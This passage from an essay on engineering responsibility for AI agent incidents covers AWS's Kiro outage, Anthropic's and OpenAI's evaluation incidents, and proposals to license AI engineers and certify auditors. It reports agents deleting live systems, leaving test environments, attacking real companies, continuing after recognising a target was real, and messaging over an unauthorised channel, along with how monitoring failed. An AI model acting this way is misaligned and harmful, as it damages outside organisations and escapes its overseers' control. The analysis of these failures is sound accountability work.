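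Amazon replied in February 2026, the day after the newspaper's report, that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the interruption affected one service, which helps customers track their cloud costs, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it. In its reply, Amazon neither confirmed nor denied the deletion, according to TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap*.

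### What the engineer had permission to do

The Financial Times reported that AWS normally required a second person to approve changes like these, but that the engineers who used Kiro did not need that approval. AWS treated the agent as an extension of the engineer running it and gave it the same permissions. Amazon told the newspaper that the engineer involved had "broader permissions than expected", and that Kiro asks for authorisation before acting unless the user changes that setting.

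Amazon did not say whose error it was. The "user" could be the engineer who ran Kiro or whoever set up her role, the set of permissions she worked under. If someone else gave her a role that bypassed the second approval, she may have broken no rule. She would still have had reason to ask whether an agent should act unchecked on a live system, but the person who set up the role would have made the more basic mistake.

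Amazon also argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool, or by hand. The permissions would have let a person with the same role delete the system too. But a company can give an experienced engineer broad permissions because it trusts her to use few of them. An engineer fixing a small fault would rarely think of deleting everything around it, whereas an agent may choose deletion as the quickest way to a working system. Permissions that are safe for an engineer can therefore be too broad for an agent acting in her name.

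After the outage, AWS made peer review mandatory for access to live systems and gave staff more training. These measures are compatible with the claim of simple user error, though The Decoder thinks they fit it poorly, because a company that expects people to make mistakes should add a second check. But they also show that AWS had let one person's mistake cause an outage. One senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable". If so, Dennis Thompson's argument about common failings applies, and the managers who set the approval rules should have taken precautions.

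The newspaper's sources also described a second outage, involving another Amazon tool. Amazon called the claim that it had affected AWS "entirely false".

Engineers outside Amazon mostly asked about access. Kyler Middleton, a software engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers should generally not be able to run commands on live systems without peer review, "AI or not". The same article cites a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells code-checking software. In the survey, 96 percent did not trust AI code to work correctly, but only 48 percent always checked it before adding it to a project.

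### The disputed sign-off rule

Amazon's shopping website had four high-severity incidents in one week in March 2026. In one, shoppers could not check out or see their accounts or product prices for six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) summarises other news organisations' reporting on internal documents. A document for a meeting about the outages originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025. According to the Financial Times, which saw both versions, somebody deleted that reference before the meeting.

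Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president in charge of Amazon's website infrastructure, wrote to staff that the site's availability had not been good. The Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer to approve AI-assisted changes, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*.

Amazon denied that it had introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. It said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, whose inaccurate advice, inferred from an outdated internal wiki, an engineer had followed. It also said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and that the Financial Times had corrected some of its initial claims.

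The public evidence does not show whether the sign-off rule existed. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* describes a different measure, a temporary reset for about 335 systems that directly affect shoppers, including ordering and payments. Treadwell called such extra checks "controlled friction". If Amazon tightened the checks on every change to those systems, whether a person or AI wrote it, its denial could be accurate even though engineers using AI faced more scrutiny. But that would not explain the report of a rule specifically for AI-assisted changes.

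Checks seem better based on the importance of the system than on the use of AI. If the engineer with the outdated wiki made the change by hand after reading the tool's advice, a rule about AI-written code would have missed it. Such a rule also depends on engineers reporting when they used AI, while a rule about payment systems covers every change to them.

Either rule takes up reviewers' time, which is already short in many software teams. Amazon cut about 30,000 corporate jobs between October 2025 and January 2026. The October cuts fell mostly on middle managers, and Roytburg does not show that they reduced the number of engineers able to review code. But a company that asks senior engineers to sign off more changes needs to reduce their other work, or they will not have time to review the changes properly.

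Amazon has since reconsidered how it judges engineers. *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026), a memo published on 27 October to the company's software engineers and their managers, advises measuring engineers by long-term outcomes. It calls measures such as the use of AI tools or the number of code changes deeply flawed, mainly because they are disconnected from what matters, and warns that using them as targets could increase costs and complexity. But it also says that these measures correlate well with the results that matter and will probably continue to do so for some time.

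This is a sensible correction to counting code changes, but Terkowitz concedes that long-term outcomes can arrive late and be hard to measure or separate from other trends. An engineer who gives an agent too many permissions may have excellent outcomes until the agent uses those permissions. Managers would learn more by also looking at how she set up the agent.

### Anthropic's tests on three real companies

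Amazon's outages affected its own services, but in 2026 agents being tested at AI laboratories also entered other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases involving Claude, the company's family of AI models. Anthropic was testing how well the models could carry out cyberattacks, and had left off the safeguards its public products have. In each test, the model had to find a piece of information hidden in a fictional company's network.

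One model entered a real company's systems and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Another released harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems and gave the model access to a security company. A third entered another company's application and stopped once it concluded that the company was real.

Irregular, a contractor that helps Anthropic test its models, supplied the test environments. Anthropic wrote the instructions, which told the models that they had no internet access. The models did have access, because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding between the two companies. Neither company knew about the error.

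The misunderstanding resembles the one at the Hyatt Regency, where the engineer and the steel fabricator each thought the other had designed the connection. Checking would have been just as easy here, since an engineer at Anthropic or Irregular could have tried to reach an outside website from the test machine. Instead, Anthropic told the models as fact something nobody had properly checked.

The contractor had also given a fictional target the name of a company with a real website. Looking up the name beforehand would have revealed the problem.

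Nobody was effectively monitoring the affected tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company watched some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally only had software review a sample of the records afterwards. The incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic later reviewed. A random sample of 10 percent would have had about a 47 percent chance of including at least one of the six, and a sample of 1 percent only about a 6 percent chance. Sampling was a poor way to find a rare, serious fault, as it was with Bun's code.

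The earliest incident happened in April. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident, Anthropic began its full review and stopped all its cyber tests. It found all three cases by the following day, so a complete search was feasible, at least once people knew what to look for.

On 27 July Anthropic notified Irregular and tried to notify the three companies. It reached only two at first, and neither had noticed the intrusion. It published its account on 30 July. Three days between finding the cases and notifying the companies is short compared with three months, but some of the intrusions had exposed passwords or other credentials, which a company would want to change immediately. Irregular also needed an early warning, because a contractor that makes a configuration error for one client may make it for others.

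### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

From 11 to 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents left an isolated test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its technical report on the incident, and said so publicly the next day.

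| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Agents entered outside systems | April 2026 at the earliest | 11–13 July 2026 |
| What the affected organisations knew | The two companies reached first had not noticed | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July |
| Laboratory discovered its agents' role | 23–24 July | 20 July |
| Laboratory told the public | 30 July | 21 July |

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a channel that OpenAI had not authorised. One person would need about 194 hours to read them all at ten seconds each. People could not have kept up, so OpenAI needed software to detect the channel and a person ready to stop the test.

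OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported. According to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*, OpenAI also set out plans to improve security around such models.

### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models and, for a shorter time, its own cyber tests. It also paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks. It then added software that blocks an agent's attempt to leave its test environment, ends the test and alerts a person. The company acknowledged that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. The first version of MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX likewise depended on a single sensor.

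Outside testers who work with unreleased models that have reduced cyber safeguards must now agree to a set of practices. Before each evaluation, they should check that the environment is sealed and that the task can be solved, because an agent that cannot complete its task often looks for another way. Monitoring must run throughout the test. Instructions to the model must list what it may and may not do, and state limits as orders instead of describing the environment. "You should not access the internet" remains a valid order even if an engineer has left a connection open.

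The incidents' effect on staffing is less clear. ITPro reported that Anthropic moved 150 product engineers to security as part of its response, but Anthropic describes a company-wide effort that began in April, before anyone had found the incidents. That effort moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and most teams had met the conditions for returning to their usual work by early summer. Anthropic acknowledges that the effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside companies. The additional engineers could not prevent the incidents because nobody had directed them to that risk.

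At Anthropic, human reviewers sometimes dismissed automated warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, so the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. The company is making these warnings harder to dismiss.

### User error, misconfiguration and model behaviour

Amazon blamed a user's error. Anthropic at first blamed mainly a faulty test set-up, and later also the behaviour of its models. These explanations place responsibility on different engineers.

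Calling an incident "user error" blames whoever set the permissions or ran the agent. That can be fair, since an engineer who controls what an agent may delete should check the settings before she starts it. But Amazon said of the March incident that its systems had "allowed an engineering team user error to have broader impact than it should have". The engineers who designed those systems, and the managers who decided which safeguards to pay for, therefore shared responsibility for the size of the outage. Blaming only the user also protects the reputation of a product that Amazon wants other companies to use. This resembles what Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, in which a human operator takes the blame and the technology is protected.

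Anthropic did not use its contractor's misconfiguration to blame the contractor. It listed precautions that either company could have taken, such as checking every route to the internet and reading the records more thoroughly. Some parts of a building project carry a licensed engineer's seal, but Irregular's environment did not, so Anthropic's engineers had more reason to test it themselves. They had chosen to run models without the usual safeguards, which made the environment the main protection for everyone outside it.

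Of the three explanations, model behaviour is the hardest to hold anyone responsible for. On 30 July Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning that the models mostly behaved as they did because of what engineers had told them. By 31 August it also blamed the models' tendency to interpret evidence in ways that preserved their belief that the test was a simulation, and their willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. In the first incident, the model continued its attack even after concluding that the company was real.

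A separate test by the UK AI Security Institute supports this change of view. The institute had deliberately given one of the same models internet access, so an accidental connection cannot explain the unauthorised actions the model took online.

Blaming the models can become another way of saying "the system did it", the habit Helen Nissenbaum criticised. Anthropic had already described both faults in reports on earlier models, so engineers planning the tests had reason to expect this kind of behaviour, even if they could not foresee which companies it would affect. This weakens the argument that the case is one of Andreas Matthias's responsibility gaps, although nobody at Anthropic chose the models' actions or could predict each one.

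They had less warning of how serious it would be. Anthropic later acknowledged that its pre-release checks "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". That is a good excuse for failing to predict such an attack, but a weak one for leaving the network connection unchecked, because the tests were meant to find out what the models could do.

The explanations are therefore compatible, and an engineer can be responsible under more than one of them. Those who train a model should reduce dangerous tendencies and report the ones that remain. Those who configure a test or a live system should assume some of these tendencies will appear and limit what the model can access. Those who monitor the model need the authority and time to stop it.

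### No engineer named

Neither Amazon nor Anthropic publicly named an engineer as responsible, and no public sanction of any individual over the incidents at Amazon, Anthropic or OpenAI is known. Employers rarely announce disciplinary action, so they may have disciplined someone privately. A licensing board could have disciplined an engineer, as Missouri's did after the Hyatt Regency collapse, only if the engineer held a licence and the board's rules covered the work.

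Anthropic wrote that, in keeping with a "blameless postmortem culture", it was approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible. A blameless postmortem is a review of a failure's causes that does not punish the people involved. Amazon has long had its own internal review, called Correction of Error.

There is a good case for such reviews. An engineer who expects to lose her job may hide the setting she got wrong, and her colleagues will then make the same mistake. Prosecuting Rafaela Vasquez after the Tempe crash did not change the conditions under which the next operator would work. Anthropic accepted responsibility as a company instead of passing it to a junior employee or to Irregular.

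Thompson's criticism of the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 applies here too. "A misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner" does not identify whose job it was to confirm that the test machines were offline. Reviewers can omit names and still state which role had that duty, whether the person in it knew, and whether she had time to do it. If no one had the duty, the fault lies with the managers who arranged the work. Without this information, outsiders cannot judge whether the new rules assign the duty to anyone.

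### Outside inquiries

US Representative Greg Casar was not satisfied with Anthropic's answers to his questions. In a follow-up letter, his office objected that the earliest incident had gone unnoticed for about three months and that nothing in the company's reply suggested its own systems would ever have caught it. Anthropic had emphasised that it found the incidents through a proactive review. It began that review before any victim complained, but only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to.

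The letter creates some accountability, but one member of Congress has little power to impose a penalty.

An official at the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed to Reuters on 30 September 2026 that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. According to Axios, the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so the disclosure cannot have prompted it.

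Independent reviewers can examine evidence that the companies don't publish. OpenAI has published METR's review of the Hugging Face incident, and Anthropic was planning a similar one when it resumed outside testing. METR can describe what went wrong but cannot punish anyone. When Anthropic first described its review, it mentioned access to all the records, which depends on the company's cooperation.

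### What suppliers leave to the customer

AWS told The Decoder that Kiro "puts developers in control" and that "users need to configure which actions Kiro can take". This describes the product, but a supplier could use the same idea in a contract to make the customer responsible for whatever the agent does. Software licences have long disclaimed liability, and agents give suppliers a further argument for doing so, because the customer decides what the agent is allowed to access.

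The argument has some merit. Suppose the water company from the first section buys an agent to manage its electricity costs. Only the company's engineers know which pumps supply a hospital, so it would be unreasonable to expect the supplier to set the limits for those pumps. The engineers should also start with narrow permissions and keep the agent away from controls it does not need.

But Amazon's own experience weakens the argument. If an engineer at the company that makes Kiro could have broader permissions than anyone expected, customers who know the product less well will make similar mistakes. Requiring approval before every action by default doesn't fully prevent this, because people may tire of the requests and turn the setting off. Suppliers can reduce the risk by making deletion a separate permission that needs a second person's approval, and by showing customers in plain language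 everything the agent can do.

Anthropic also assigns duties to the other party in its requirements for outside testers. These requirements seem reasonable because the testers control the test environments and Anthropic follows the same practices in its own tests. But the testers depend on Anthropic to tell them how its models tend to behave, just as pilots depended on Boeing to tell them about MCAS. A contract that makes a customer or contractor responsible for containing an agent should therefore require the supplier to disclose the agent's known faults, report incidents promptly and hand over the records needed to investigate them.

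The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautions that disclosures from two laboratories in nine days do not establish a pattern across the industry. But they do make the risk foreseeable. After July 2026, an engineer who connects an agent to live systems without checking what it can reach will find it harder to argue that nobody could have expected it to go further than she intended.

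## Proposals to license or certify the people who build and oversee AI

Most American engineers who write or configure software do not need a licence, so those involved in the agent incidents of 2025 and 2026 may not have had one that could be revoked. Some reformers want to license the people who build and run AI systems, while others would certify outsiders who check those systems. The argument over licensing is older than modern AI and became serious in the late 1990s, when Texas set out to license software engineers.

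### Texas, the ACM and an exam few people took

State licensing laws mainly cover engineers who offer services directly to the public or submit designs for official approval. Nearly all states exempt engineers who work for a company, usually on the grounds that the company answers for its products. A consultant who designs a bridge for a county needs a licence, but an engineer who designs brakes for a carmaker generally does not. Communications of the ACM's *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?*, which explains the findings of an ACM task force, estimates that about 40 percent of civil engineers and 10 percent of electrical engineers held licences in 2001.

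The Texas licensing board asked the ACM and the IEEE Computer Society to help define an exam for software engineers. The ACM appointed a panel, and when it asked the board's representatives why they wanted the licence, they replied, "To assure the public safety." According to *Not Now, Not Like This* in Communications of the ACM, the panel agreed that no form of licensing could do that, because there were no building codes for programs. The ACM's council voted in May 1999 to oppose licensing as premature. In June 2000 the ACM left the committee it shared with the IEEE Computer Society because, as Communications of the ACM explained, it thought the committee's work had become too closely tied to licensing.

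Some council members also worried that the licensing bodies, which were funded by licence fees, saw programmers as a growing market. Engineering associations in Canada had sued a Newfoundland university for teaching "software engineering" outside its engineering college.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson chaired the task force, and Helen Nissenbaum, who had described the barriers to accountability in computing, was a member. The task force concluded unanimously that licensing the people who write safety-critical software would be neither practical nor effective. Almost all of them would be exempt because they worked for companies or the government. The general engineering exam covered chemistry, fluid mechanics and thermodynamics, which most of them had never needed. Examiners took about three years to update an exam and used only multiple-choice questions, which could hardly test whether someone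 can make a dangerous system safe.

It was also unclear who would need the licence. The task force asked whether someone who configures a business software package is practising software engineering. That question is harder to answer now that an engineer can direct agents through a whole project without writing any code.

Some contributors to Communications of the ACM disagreed with the ACM's opposition to licensing software engineers. One replied that states would license them with or without the ACM's advice, and another argued that licensing had a good record of helping fields mature. The ACM's council had considered that second argument and decided that the possible harm outweighed the benefit. Supporters and opponents of licensing AI engineers still disagree about whether a licence should certify knowledge a field already has or push the field to develop it.

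The supporters went ahead without the ACM. NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018) reports that NSPE, the IEEE Computer Society, IEEE-USA and the Texas board developed a national exam. C+S Engineer's *NCEES approves new P.E. exam in software engineering* reports that ten state boards had written in support of it. NCEES first offered the exam in 2013 and counted 81 candidates over the first five sittings, about 16 per sitting. Only 19 people registered for April 2018. NCEES policy requires a committee to review any exam that attracts fewer than 50 first-time candidates in two consecutive sittings. NCEES dropped the software exam after April 2019.

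IEEE-USA InSight attributes the software exam's low numbers partly to the general exam, which candidates had to pass first and for which many competent software engineers had the wrong background. Candidates who pass it can still take a computer engineering exam. The low numbers are weak evidence about whether licensing would protect the public, because hardly anyone's job required the licence and few people will sit two exams if they don't have to.

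### A named person who can reject a project

In August 2021, NSPE answered a request from NIST for ideas on managing AI risks. Its response, *The National Society of Professional Engineers Response to Docket ID No. NIST-2021-0004* (2021), recommended putting one qualified person in charge of decisions that protect the public. This could be a licensed engineer, or someone whom a reputable professional or industry organisation had qualified by education, examination and experience. That person would have the authority to approve or reject the process, method or other characteristics of a particular AI project.

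The society claimed that such a person "will prioritize safety over profit or a rush to innovation", which is too hopeful. Jack Gillum had the licence and the authority, and he sealed the Hyatt Regency's structural drawings without reviewing the critical one. Still, the proposal directly addresses a failure in several of the later cases. At Uber, managing the risks of testing was nobody's main job, so nobody clearly had the authority to keep the cars off the road until Volvo's brakes worked with Uber's software.

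In its first position statement on AI, NSPE (2023) addressed a much larger group than one named person. It held that individuals who "design, develop, or oversee" AI systems with a direct impact on public safety should meet the same standards as licensed engineers. NSPE has since added people who deploy such systems, and added energy and water to its examples of critical fields. The position now seems to cover the water engineer from the first section, even though a vendor wrote her software.

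The current statement is unclear about who would need a licence. Its opening sentence includes "deploy", but its paragraph on licensure omits the word and lists people who "consult, design, develop, or oversee". The phrase "held to the same standards" could mean that these people need a licence or only that they should be equally qualified and accountable, although the same paragraph refers to licensing AI engineers. The statement also does not mention the exemption for company employees. Unless states changed that exemption, most people who build AI would still need no licence. State boards have told licensed engineers how to check AI-drafted work, but most AI developers do not answer to those boards.

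NSPE's 2021 proposal seems more workable. It resembles the rules for buildings, under which hundreds of people may work on a design but only the one who authorises it for submission needs a licence. Licensing everyone who designs, develops, deploys or oversees a system would bring back the task force's question of where to draw the line. NSPE's members would probably gain work under either version, which is a reason to examine its arguments closely but not to dismiss them. Germany already requires supervisors of driverless vehicles to have a technical qualification.

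### Sharma's Hippocratic oath

Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, makes the fullest academic case for a licence in "AI's Hippocratic Oath". Sharma (2025) argues that companies competing to sell AI push engineers to cut corners, that governments lack the expertise to regulate the details, and that people harmed by AI rarely succeed in court. She would therefore make individual engineers responsible, as doctors are. The scheme has five parts:

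1. AI degrees would have to include safety, security and ethics, which very few require now.
2. A federal board would license the people who build commercial AI products. Members of the public would sit on it, and the board would decide which tasks count as AI engineering. Academic research and open-source work need not require a licence.
3. The board and professional associations would write detailed technical and ethical standards for each field. Sharma's model is the manual psychiatrists use for diagnosis, which took thousands of experts six years to prepare.
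4. People harmed by a product could sue the engineer for malpractice, and she could not escape this by contract.
5. The board could fine careless engineers, suspend them or revoke their licences.

Licensing and malpractice liability would together make it easier for an engineer to refuse when her manager wants something unsafe. Sharma compares the engineer to a doctor whose hospital wants her to see twice as many patients. The doctor can refuse if her care would fall below the professional standard, because complying would be malpractice. Employers would probably pay for engineers' malpractice insurance, which would give them a reason not to ask for unsafe work. An engineer could also take her licence to another firm or use it to start her own.

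Sharma also draws on the Hyatt Regency case. Large AI projects have many teams that seldom talk to each other, so each can treat a fault as someone else's. Under her proposal, a professional association could hold the person who gives final approval responsible for the whole product, from the training data to the safety tests.

She opens with the rush in 2020 to build AI tools against COVID-19. Developers produced hundreds, some within four weeks. One review she cites examined 62 models that used chest scans to diagnose the disease or predict its course, and found none fit for clinical use.

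Suppose a company gives an engineer four weeks to build such a tool. In the third week she discovers that most of the healthy scans in her training data came from children, while the scans of sick patients came from adults. The program may have learned to tell children from adults. The sales director has promised to deliver the tool to a hospital on Monday and still wants to.

Without a licensing scheme, an engineer can object to a tool, but the company can give the work to a colleague who won't. Under Sharma's scheme, a standard for medical imaging might require a test on patients from a hospital that had supplied no training data. The engineer could refuse to approve the tool until that test was done, and any colleague who approved it without the test would also risk their licence. If the colleague approved it and a patient was harmed, the patient could sue. The board could also act on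 the engineer's complaint before anyone was hurt. The company would have to pay for the test, postpone the sale or drop the tool.

The studies Sharma cites found "basic errors" in how developers had trained or tested their tools for diagnosing COVID-19. A profession does not need to be mature to forbid such errors. A general rule about training data would have been enough, even though no detailed standard for diagnosing the new disease could have existed in the spring of 2020.

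### Objections to a licence

Sharma answers the ACM's old objection that the field has no settled body of knowledge by arguing that other professions lack one too. Doctors, for example, prescribe some drugs without knowing why they work. A standard can forbid the worst practices and require the precautions the field has found, while leaving room for disagreement about the rest.

This is persuasive for some of the failures in the agent incidents. A standard could easily have required engineers at Anthropic and its contractor to try reaching the internet from a test machine before telling the models that they had no access. It is less persuasive on how much testing would show that an agent will keep to its instructions in an untried situation. A licence might lead the public to think that engineers can answer that question, as the ACM feared about software in general. That risk is a good reason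 for a board to say plainly what its licence does not certify.

Incumbents might also capture the board. Nearly a third of American workers are in licensed occupations, and Sharma accepts that some licences do more to keep competitors out than to protect customers. On average, cosmetologists must train for ten times as many days as emergency medical technicians. Doctors on medical boards have limited entry to their own profession, and the boards often lack the money to investigate complaints. Sharma would fund the AI board properly, give half its seats to people who do not practise AI engineering, and let the Federal Trade Commission enforce the standards.

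These are sensible precautions, but many of the people who know most about advanced AI work for a handful of companies. If they wrote the standards, they might require tests only those companies could afford. Another objection, made by computer scientists at Rice University in Communications of the ACM, is that licensing in Texas could stop most leading researchers in advanced software from advising companies there.

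An American licence would not directly bind engineers abroad, so a company could avoid the requirement by having its models trained in another country. The government could address this by requiring a licensed engineer's signature on any tool sold for hospitals or water systems in the United States, whoever built it. To sign honestly, the engineer would need real involvement in the foreign team's decisions, much as North Carolina requires of engineers who supervise outsiders.

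Models that anyone can download for free are harder to control because there may be no sale to block. In Sharma's example, a profession forbids its members to release highly capable models openly, so Meta could not make its engineers do so. But she also suggests exempting research and open-source work from the licence, and a company might describe an open release as research.

The most serious difficulty with licensing is that managers make many of the important decisions. Uber's managers moved from two operators to one, and the software company studied by He and colleagues set a target for merged code changes but none for review. Under California's definition of responsible charge, managers who only set deadlines and budgets are not doing engineering, so a similar licence would not cover them.

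He can also look for an engineer who will agree. Suppose a company has ten engineers who could approve an unsafe product, and each independently has a 90 percent chance of refusing. The chance that all ten refuse is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent, so the company would find a willing signer almost two times in three. A board could make this harder by requiring engineers to enter each refusal and its reasons in the project's records, and requiring the next engineer to read and answer them. She could not then claim she did not know about the children's scans. Without such a rule and some protection against dismissal, the power to refuse would depend too much on every engineer being brave.

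### Malpractice without a licence

Sharma believes that courts will not apply a professional standard to AI engineers unless they are licensed. Bryan Choi, a professor of law and computer science at Ohio State University, thinks a licence is neither necessary nor sufficient.

*Software as a Profession* (Choi, 2020) starts from the fact that American courts have uniformly refused to hold software developers to a malpractice standard. It can be hard to say whether developers were careless even when their software plainly failed. For the 2020 Iowa caucuses, a small firm had less than two months to build an app for reporting results. Nobody tested the app independently, and it crashed on caucus night and gave incomplete totals. The firm's chief executive defended the amount of effort by calling the app "basically a calculator". Critics later found many faults, but these do not settle how much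 testing a reasonable developer would have done.

In an ordinary negligence case, a jury can decide that a common practice is unreasonable. Malpractice law uses a *customary care* standard, under which the jury asks only whether the professional departed from what practitioners customarily do. A minority approach can count as customary if responsible practitioners support it. The standard mainly lets the profession, rather than the jury, decide what was acceptable. Choi stresses that it is neither higher nor lower than ordinary care.

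He thinks it is justified when the work depends on judgment because the science is uncertain, harm sometimes occurs even when practitioners are competent, and society needs the service anyway. Conventional software development meets all three conditions in his view. Degrees, licences and codes of ethics do not decide the matter.

The ACM task force assumed that a licence would expose software engineers to malpractice suits. It had seen insurance premiums of up to $50,000 a year in other professions and feared that software engineers' premiums could be very high. It also feared that insurers and juries would come to decide what good engineering was. Choi's standard would limit the influence of juries but not of insurers.

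Choi (2024), in *AI Malpractice*, is more doubtful about applying a malpractice standard to people who train AI models. Developers of ordinary software write each line for a purpose, and their choices can go wrong in countless ways. A modeller chooses a learning method, some settings and the training data, often copying what has worked for others, and the training process then produces the model. This involves fewer human choices, and error rates are easier to measure. Experts may therefore come to agree on basic standards, which would let courts apply ordinary negligence.

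Choi also questions whether society needs AI yet. He compares it to flying in the early twentieth century, when courts held aircraft operators liable for crashes without proof of fault because aviation was dangerous and not yet essential. He recommends the same strict liability for AI in the near term. As AI becomes part of everyday life, courts could move to malpractice or ordinary negligence, depending on how much experts agree. In Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, Rebecca Crootof agrees that strict liability is the better standard for now.

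Tobey, in *Software Malpractice in the Age of AI*, warns technology companies that courts' old reluctance to recognize software malpractice may not last. AI software is replacing doctors, lawyers and others who already face malpractice claims. It would be odd for a patient to lose that protection because a program made the diagnosis instead of a doctor.

Sharma replies to Choi that the field's immaturity is the reason to create a profession, since a profession would write the standards that courts now lack. But a standard of customary care protects an engineer who follows common practice, even if the practice is poor. If most laboratories reviewed only a sample of their agents' test records, an engineer who did the same might have a good defence. The Missouri Court of Appeals avoided that result in the Hyatt Regency case because a statute overrode the custom. Sharma's scheme would need binding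 standards that do the same.

Strict liability and a licence could also exist together because they serve different purposes. Strict liability would compensate a patient without requiring her to show what went wrong in the training data. It would not establish which of the company's engineers should have noticed the children's scans, or give that engineer grounds for refusing an order.

Choi's analysis mainly concerns people who train models. Engineers who configure agents often face simpler questions, such as whether an agent repairing a fault needed permission to delete the whole system. A jury could judge that with an expert's help, so ordinary negligence may suit these engineers better than malpractice or strict liability.

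### Certifying the checkers

California has begun with the people who inspect AI from outside. On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws, SB 813 (GovBuddy, 2026) and AB 1405 (CalMatters, 2026). According to MLex (2026), SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

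A California Assembly analysis of SB 813, written in July before the final version, defines an independent verification organisation as an AI auditor that a state agency has recognised for its expertise. A covered audit checks either whether a system complies with state law or how it compares with an "advanced safety standard".

Registering auditors does not by itself make anyone hire one. Businesses can currently choose whether to seek independent testing, according to CIO Dive. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex that she expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit", and members of both parties introduced a federal bill in July. Illinois requires audits, so the question of who is competent and independent enough to do them is more pressing there.

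Some of an auditor's duties would make little sense for an engineer in charge. The table draws on analyses of earlier versions of the California bills, so the enacted wording may differ.

| | Engineer in responsible charge | AI auditor in California |
|---|---|---|
| Who can do it | A licensed individual | A person, partnership or corporation |
| Part in the work | Makes or approves the main decisions | Assesses a system on behalf of someone else |
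| Independence | Works for the client or employer and must disclose conflicts of interest | Must avoid conflicts of interest |
| What the work should establish | That the design is sound | Whether the system meets the law or a standard |
| Response to a fault | Corrects or rejects the design | Records the finding |

The main duty auditors have beyond those of engineers is independence. AGORA, a database of AI laws, summarises the March 2026 version of AB 1405 as prohibiting conflicts of interest and unauthorised disclosure of information, with a state agency handling reports of misconduct. Engineers also owe their clients confidentiality, but an engineer in charge is supposed to be closely involved in a project, whereas an auditor who helped redesign a system would be judging her own work at the next audit.

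Boeing's authorised representatives lacked an outside auditor's independence. But an outside auditor may arrive after the important decisions and see only the records the company gives her. She may also find it awkward to criticise a company that chose her and could replace her next year, so a rule against conflicts of interest should cover how auditors are chosen and paid.

Auditors need standards as much as licensed engineers do. An auditor can test a company's claim that no agent can delete data without a second person's approval, but she would struggle to certify that an agent is safe in general. Her findings can become outdated when the company installs a new model or gives an agent another login, so she would need to repeat the audit after significant changes.

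Even a good audit helps only if someone inside the company can act on it. If an auditor discovers that a pump agent can switch off its own alarms, residents are no safer until someone at the water company with the authority to disconnect the agent does so. NSPE's 2021 proposal would have required the company to name that person.
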